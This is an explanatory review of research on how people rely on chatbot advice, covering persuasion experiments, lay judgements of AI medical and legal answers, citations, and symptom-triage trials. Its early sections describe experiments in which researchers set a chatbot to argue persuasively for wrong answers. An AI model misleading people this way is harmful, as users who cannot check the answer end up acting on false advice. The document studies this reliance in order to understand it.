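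Confidence also affects whether people can tell good advice from bad. In the final conversations of Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it did not. Participants were right 51% of the time beforehand and 47% afterward. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimate that true claims have an advantage of only about 1 point when the listener is 50% confident, but about 17 points at 90%. Knowing something about a question helps people resist a false answer, but people mostly consult an adviser about things they don't know.

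However, people who resisted a false answer did not learn to distrust the adviser. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, 81% switched to its answer when it was true and 48% when it was false. Many people therefore rejected its false answers, yet by the fifth conversation they were no more wary of it than people who had heard four true answers. The researchers suggest that they may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as often.

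Even people who had feedback could not tell why the adviser was wrong. Those who used the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 1 thought it about equally likely that it was making errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Errors would be a reason to doubt its knowledge of physics, whereas they would have reason to stop using it for anything if it had been told to mislead them.

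Experiment 3 also tested how much the conversation itself mattered by giving some participants only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer. With feedback, they followed hints from a reliable source 25% of the time and from an unreliable one 6% of the time. People can therefore learn that a source is usually wrong without talking to it, but an unreliable adviser that could argue its case still persuaded 21%.

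### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, to GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. This measures reliance, although the paper often calls it trust. The chatbot already led in first conversations, where it persuaded 83% of people when the two sides disagreed, against 50% for the humans.

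The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and the researchers assigned them an answer to defend whether or not they believed it. Their typical message was about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. So the result does not mean that people would follow a chatbot over their doctor. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the chatbot recognised it as an AI, so its lead did not depend on people mistaking it for a human.

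A chatbot's track record of accuracy also affected how persuasive it was more than a human's did. In the final conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and the one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have argued so poorly, even for correct answers, that they got little credit for being right.

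Confidence in their own judgement likely helps explain why people in the older studies abandoned a good model while these participants kept following a bad chatbot. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to win by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. Participants became more confident in their own forecasts and bet on the model less often, though their confidence in the model stayed about the same. In Experiment 1 of the chatbot study, participants had almost no confidence in their own answers, so without the adviser they would have been guessing. Someone asking about an unfamiliar symptom is usually in a similar position.

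The chatbot experiments have limits. The participants in the first three were psychology students with an average age of about 21. Nobody earned more for answering correctly, and the questions, such as where the water level in a pool would go, had no bearing on their lives. People might be more careful with a question about their own health, or they might be frightened and more willing to be told what to do. The chatbot was also set up to argue for the wrong answer four times in a row, while current chatbots are right far more often, so relying heavily on one from the start may be sensible for many questions. The experiments are better evidence of what happens to that reliance when the chatbot is wrong and nobody says so than of whether the reliance was sensible to begin with.

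### How feedback goes missing in medicine and law

None of these experiments involved medical or legal decisions, so applying their results to such decisions requires extrapolation. Participants received feedback within seconds, on one answer at a time, from a source they had no reason to doubt. People who get medical or legal advice rarely receive feedback like this.

Delay can make it harder to learn from an AI adviser's mistakes. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot in March whether the landlord can keep the deposit, and a court rules on it in November. By then the tenant may not remember exactly what the chatbot said or how sure it sounded. The model that gave the advice may also be unavailable. Jones and colleagues, for example, lost access to GPT-4.5 partway through their research. What the tenant learns about one model may not be true of its replacement.

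It is also hard to judge advice by its outcome because outcomes have many causes. A tenant may lose a dispute because the advice was bad, because the photographs of the flat were unclear or because the landlord lied convincingly. In medicine, most minor complaints get better anyway. Suppose 90% of people with a sore back recover within six weeks after good advice and 80% after bad advice. A woman thinks there is an even chance that her chatbot's advice was good. If she recovers, she should raise that chance only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If she doesn't, she should lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. Failing to recover is stronger evidence about the advice, but it is rare, so most people who took the bad advice will get better and think well of it.

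People find it hard to trace a bad result to its cause even in a simple game. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play naval battle games of up to seven minutes each, dividing five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack, and another how many to keep for defence. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure or blamed the wrong adviser. The study was small, and all the players were used to video games. Still, they had to look back over only a few minutes, whereas a patient who has consulted a chatbot, a pharmacist and a sister may have to look back over months.

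Some choices prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise, as Logg and colleagues point out about choosing an employee or a partner. This makes feedback lopsided. A court may correct a chatbot that wrongly tells a tenant they have a strong claim, but if it wrongly tells them they have no claim, they drop the matter and nobody corrects the error. A patient whom a chatbot rightly sends to hospital may come home with a clear scan and conclude that the chatbot is alarmist. After a few such visits, the patient might start to ignore good advice.

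Mistakes are also easy to miss because they are uncommon. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of someone's medical and legal questions wrong. If they ask 40 questions over a few years, they should expect about two wrong answers. But if they learn the truth about only ten of the 40, the chance that all ten were right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most people in this position would honestly report that the chatbot had never given them a wrong answer.

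Some advice is easier to test. Anyone can look up whether a court case exists, when a deadline falls or what dose is printed on a packet. People who check these details can find out whether the adviser got them wrong, although not everyone checks. But a person can confirm every fact in a letter to a landlord and still not know whether sending it was wise.

### Whether trust carries from one subject to another

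People get quick feedback on many other things they ask chatbots about, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. They may then trust a chatbot's medical advice partly because it did well on those tasks.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's expectations of an AI carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 US adults used a simulated AI assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively, and the order of the tasks varied. Participants did ten rounds of each task, saw the correct answer after every round, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. For every 10 percentage points higher a participant's final estimate was on one task, their first estimate on the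 next was 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, and this seems too strict. A person who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are related can reasonably take success at one task as some evidence about another. But carry-over does more harm if people are slow to correct it, and these participants were. The study compared them with a standard rule for revising a belief:

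change in belief = (outcome − belief) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 100 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n* is the number of earlier answers the person's starting belief counts as. The researchers estimated *n* by asking people in advance what they would think after a right answer and after a wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 80% with an *n* of 9, and the first answer is wrong. The rule gives (0 − 80)/(9 + 1), a fall of 8 points to 72%. On average, participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would leave them at 76%. They received feedback on every answer, and the benchmark came from their own predictions of how they would react.

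An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

The evidence is less consistent on how people generalize from an AI's performance on easy questions to hard ones. When a human expert fails at something simple, it is especially worrying. Anthis and colleagues expected people to judge their diagram tool the same way, but participants who saw it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. They cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than mistakes on hard tasks. These findings are all about failures, so they provide little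 evidence on whether easy successes raise trust.

The most direct evidence comes from Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues. The adviser built its record on questions that participants felt sure about (average confidence was 91%), and the final question was one they were very unsure of. The record still affected reliance on that question, where the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of people and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. But in Experiment 2, where nobody had feedback, every adviser persuaded about 90% of people, so a good record could raise reliance only a little. In Experiment 4, the reliable chatbot's success rate at persuading people rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which could be chance. A fairer comparison, between conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the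 researchers had not planned this analysis and the result was only just significant.

Known failures therefore seem to lower people's reliance on AI advisers for harder questions more clearly than successes raise it. These experiments did not test whether a chatbot that corrects someone's grammar for a year becomes more persuasive about their chest pain. If people start out relying on chatbots as much as they did in these experiments, a year of accurate grammar corrections may matter mostly because it gives them no reason to become more careful.

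## Why answers that sound expert are believed

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed the chatbot's advice at high rates from the first conversation, before it had a track record. They must have relied on something else, such as what they already thought of chatbots or how the answers read.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the general problem in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001). A novice hears two experts disagree and has no opinion of their own that is good enough to settle the matter. Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes do better, using five kinds of evidence:

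- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other's
- whether further experts agree
- qualifications, and ratings by people able to judge experts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Novices can rarely assess an expert's argument directly, because much of it consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine. But they may notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is much less sure about speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. A chatbot imitates these signs of expertise very well, because it can reply within seconds to any objection the user thinks of, whether or not its answer is right. Usually no rival is present to raise the objections the user missed.

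Agreement between experts is worth something only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim *H*, and a second now agrees. The value of the second opinion depends on this ratio:

P(second agrees | first endorses *H*, and *H* is true) / P(second agrees | first endorses *H*, and *H* is false)

If two chatbots each get 90% of yes-or-no legal questions right, how much their agreement should count depends on whether they make the same mistakes. A tenant with no view either way asks the first whether a claim is still in time, and it says yes, so the tenant should be 90% sure. If the second makes its mistakes independently, it is nine times as likely to say yes when the claim is in time as when it isn't, so its agreement should make the tenant almost 99% sure. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it would agree whether or not the claim is in time, and the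 tenant should stay at 90%. Developers train chatbots on much of the same text, so two of them probably fall in between. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, but agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea.

A chatbot has no professional qualifications. Developers can point to its scores on medical licensing exams, but a doctor's licence also reflects supervised work with patients. Users have better evidence about the interests behind a chatbot's advice, because they can find out which company runs it. Goldman shows why such interests matter with a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

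Goldman thinks that an expert's record may be the best evidence of their expertise. Ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. A chatbot's record could be used in the same way, but people who take medical or legal advice from one seldom learn how good the advice was. Many users therefore have little to judge by except the answer itself, and Goldman considered polish the least trustworthy sign of expertise.

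### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how laypeople judge medical answers from the text alone. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Four physicians judged the GPT-3 answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They used 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 doctors' answers in three experiments with about 100 people each.

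In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Lay rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
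| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on the first three measures, and the low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the answers in the low-accuracy group were doubtful rather than wrong. An answer fell into that group even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes" when asked whether it was accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

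The doctors' answers were also unpolished. One, on how an American football player should tape his hands, misspells "circulation" and contains a sentence that goes nowhere. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Someone who knows nothing about lungs could easily take this for the more careful answer.

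In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Each answer was either plainly right or plainly wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. They were slightly more sceptical about medicine than about the other topics. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, participants trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, so they did care about accuracy but couldn't judge it on their own.

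*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small test of newer chatbots. Five physicians gave clearly different ratings to the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. Where physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate and complete, laypeople tended to find them harder to understand.

### Legal advice with the source hidden or shown

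*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 UK residents. The researchers prepared 18 cases about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on a Reddit forum. For each case, they obtained advice from a specialist lawyer and from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9.

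| Experiment | Participants | Source of advice | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know who had written it, and about equally willing to act on either when they did. In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell the two apart. Given one text of each kind, a participant had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing.

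Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so the ratings cannot show that anyone was misled, but one case shows how someone could be. In it, a person wrote that their father had a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o explained what this section forbids. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. Nothing in GPT-4o's reply would make a reader suspect that it might be explaining the wrong law.

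### Length and technical vocabulary

In both studies, the AI's answers were shorter on average than the experts', so greater length cannot explain why people preferred the AI's. GPT-3's answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' 47, while GPT-4o's averaged 124 and the lawyers' 170. But when people compare answers from the same AI, greater length does make them more confident in an answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. One experiment varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in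 about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A longer explanation gives an expert more to check, but most of these participants did not know enough to check it.

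Many chatbots now display reasoning before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that this encourages people to credit a chatbot with superior understanding and to defer to it. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the extra text could raise users' confidence without helping them find mistakes, though they did not test reasoning displays.

The evidence on technical vocabulary is weaker. GPT-4o's legal advice was harder to read than the lawyers', scoring 72 to their 57 on Lix, a formula based on long words and long sentences. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. But GPT-3's medical answers were about as readable as the doctors' by a similar formula, and people said they understood GPT-3's better. An AI's answer can do well without hard words, and neither study tested the effect of hard words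 separately from other features of the answers.

Whether advice sounds expert also depends on which experts a person has met. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot in each pair followed medical guidelines. The other recommended what local doctors often give, such as antibiotics for the cold, and most participants preferred it. Their reasons varied but drew on the care they had come to expect. The researchers cite a study in India in which up to 88% of the doctors surveyed said they prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which the drugs do not treat. When the researchers added a brief explanation of why the usual treatment was unsuitable, preferences in a second group of 100 shifted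 towards the guideline advice.

### Stated confidence

How sure a model sounds strongly affects people's confidence in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with wording that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and participants' confidence followed the wording for every model. Such wording would be useful if it matched the model's accuracy, but here the researchers chose it for the experiment.

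Warren and colleagues also assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were correct. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The assigned confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small.

People also disagree about what an AI's "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

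*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term *Epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. The paper attributes this to the design of language models, which it describes as having no internal way to test claims. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this description goes too far. When they used the probabilities that models assigned to their answers to separate right answers from wrong ones, they scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it was evident in the explanations. Rewording answers to include more of this information is one possible safeguard.

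### Labels that name the source

In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants saw a randomly chosen label that attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. Participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly increase trust in its low-accuracy answers.

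In the legal study, the gap between GPT-4o and the lawyers was much smaller among people who knew the source of the advice. They rated the lawyers' advice higher than a separate group who did not know the source (7.30 against 6.74), and they did not rate GPT-4o's advice lower. However, the statistical evidence that the label changed the gap was weak. Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that people gave more weight to numerical estimates when they thought an algorithm had produced them. So an AI label does not reliably raise or lower laypeople's trust.

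People who use a chatbot know that an AI is answering, so the condition that showed the source is closer to ordinary use. In that condition, people rated the AI and the lawyers about equally. The preference for AI advice when the source was hidden is better evidence about the writing than about whom people would choose to consult.

### Citations

A citation gives readers a way to check an answer, but it can also persuade people who do not check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Some participants unknowingly got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though real ones raised it more, and five raised it no more than one did.

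Participants could hover over a link to see where it led, but did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had links. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 39 of 1,000 US users said that they never verified a chatbot's answers. Both can be true, since a person who checks one answer in 20 can honestly say that they verify some.

Citations may increase trust less than Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests. In Warren and colleagues' larger experiment, participants did not trust answers with source icons significantly more than answers with nothing added.

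Physicians are much better able than laypeople to judge a medical source. In an experiment that Chanda and colleagues reported in August 2026, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw an answer from an AI system built on the model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

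| Physician's decision | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians were much more likely to adopt its advice, whether right or wrong, and they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. With such a citation, they switched to right advice 77% of the time and to wrong advice 65% of the time, a gap of 12 points. When no citation seemed supportive, the figures were 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points.

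Taking the citations into account was still sensible. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated it found a supportive citation, and on 66% of the others. But a cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

The experiment cannot show that citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions.

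Wrong advice that cites sources is likely to mislead laypeople more than physicians. The physicians resisted wrong advice best when they had read the cited passages and judged them inadequate. A layperson who does not open the link, or cannot follow a dermatology textbook, lacks that protection, but the citation can still make the answer look well supported. This is an inference, because Chanda and colleagues tested no laypeople, and Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions. It also applies less to sources written for the public. If a chatbot says that a sudden, severe headache can wait, and cites a health service's page on headaches, a reader who opens the page may find a plain warning to get help at once.

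### When it may be reasonable to prefer the AI

People who prefer AI answers may still be right to do so. If an AI gives better advice on average than the alternative, someone who follows it will usually do better, even if they were drawn to its style. There is evidence that some AI systems have reached this level. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared discussions of difficult cases by an AI system called CaBot with those that human experts had written for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without knowing which was which, they rated CaBot's higher for overall quality, justification and citations. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials. The ratings don't measure how often the diagnoses were correct, but physicians are less easily impressed by medical vocabulary than lay readers are.

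Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines *AI preemptionism*, the philosophical view that a person should let the answer of a sufficiently reliable AI replace their own reasons, because mixing in their less reliable judgement risks making the result worse. For example, when participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

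It can be rational to believe right and wrong answers equally. Someone who cannot tell them apart should trust each to the same degree, equal to the model's overall accuracy on questions of that kind. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants overestimated this accuracy for the multiple-choice questions, but the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the chosen questions right and PaLM2 got 50%. The same participants' estimates might have been more accurate for a more typical set of questions.

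Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. An AI can miss something the user knows and may still answer without hesitation. He proposes that people defer to an AI with a well-established advantage unless the question falls outside the area in which the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

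A layperson can apply some of these conditions. A patient can tell when a doctor disagrees with a chatbot, and may realise that they never mentioned the blood thinner they take, but only if they know the drug might matter. It is harder still to tell whether a question falls within the area where a chatbot has been validated. Researchers can test a system that reads chest scans on that one task, but a general-purpose chatbot will answer almost anything in much the same tone.

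The case for deferring to a chatbot depends on evidence that it does well on the kind of question being asked. Sounding expert isn't such evidence, because people rated even GPT-3's answers as highly as doctors'. Today's models are far more accurate, so the same trust will lead people to good advice more often, but it didn't arise because they noticed the improvement.

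## What happens when people ask a chatbot about symptoms

An accurate chatbot can still fail to help someone with a symptom. The person has to describe the symptom, the chatbot has to work out what it might mean and suggest what to do, and the person then has to understand the suggestion and act on it. Any of these steps can go wrong, often before a doctor is involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in KFF's winter poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

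### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows where consultations fail. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

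The participants were UK adults who imagined that they were the patient. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group, with at most two from any participant.

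They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one when chatting with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts its figure at over 40%. The middle column of the table shows that the chatbots' suggestions to users were less accurate than the models' answers alone, and that the users' own answers were less accurate still.

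### What the user reports

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

Participants had all the details in writing, but they didn't necessarily know which ones mattered. Doctors deal with this by taking a history, asking about things the patient hasn't thought to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one. Giving a chatbot a complete written case doesn't test whether it can take a history, because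 whoever wrote the case has already done that work.

Leaving out a detail can greatly change a chatbot's advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes messages to GPT-4o from two participants with the same headache scenario. One wrote about "a terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, fluids and a painkiller. The other described the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis. The scenario was a bleed around the brain, so following the first reply could have been fatal.

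Only the second person mentioned a sudden onset, which is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was right to treat that message as more alarming. News reports overlooked this when they presented the case as a chatbot changing its advice over trivial differences in wording. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache had started, even though a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are themselves warning signs. A single pair of conversations also cannot show that the missing detail caused the different reply, since a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time.

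### What the chatbot suggests and what the user keeps

The chatbots caused some of the failures. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another two, it focused on a minor phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether the problem could be related to stress.

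The fall from about 95% to about 69% probably overstates how much information was lost. The researchers asked the models for relevant conditions when testing them alone, but a participant might ask only what to do, and a chatbot could answer that well without naming a condition.

The loss after the suggestion is harder to explain away. If a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations and fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, then participants left it out in roughly half or more of the conversations where it came up. This is underreliance, which may occur even among people who rate a chatbot's medical answers as highly as a doctor's.

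In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people usually ended up agreeing with the chatbot. But that chatbot argued for one of two possible answers, while the chatbots in the medical trial mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of which were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, about 60% as many, so someone who shortened the list at random would drop a correct suggestion about four times in ten. The conditions participants listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the chatbots' suggestions.

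Much of this underreliance may therefore have had little to do with distrust. Participants could have believed everything the chatbot told them and still not known which possibility to take seriously. One participant did show some distrust, withholding information to test the chatbot's suggestions, while another came to trust it because "the AI seemed pretty confident". The trial cannot show how common each attitude was. It also cannot provide the ratios of corrected mistakes and lost right answers described earlier, because participants gave no answer before consulting the chatbot.

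*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. These experiments mostly measured what people said they would do about an imaginary illness, which may not match what they would do about a real one.

### What the user decides

Using a chatbot made no clear difference to whether participants chose the right care, which matters more than naming the right condition. Participants who used one chose the best course of action less than 44.2% of the time, and the control group did about equally well. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

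When given the full scenarios, the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a person who copied their answers would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Copying them would have improved people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but the models' own errors in judging urgency were a larger shortfall.

The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% also looks less damning when compared with the control group's results. Participants made decisions of about the same quality whether they used a chatbot or had a search engine and the NHS website, which are a good alternative. Someone without access to such a site might gain more from a chatbot. But Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better.

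None of the participants was ill, and each received £2.25. Unlike real patients, they also had a written scenario to consult.

### How well newer chatbots judge urgency

OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models do better on medical tests, but those scores may not reliably predict how well people will do with the models. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

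In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can connect to a user's health data. Two days later, researchers began testing its *triage*, or how it judges how soon and where a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 answers to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Doctors had agreed on a single correct level of care for half of the cases.

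| Correct level of care | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

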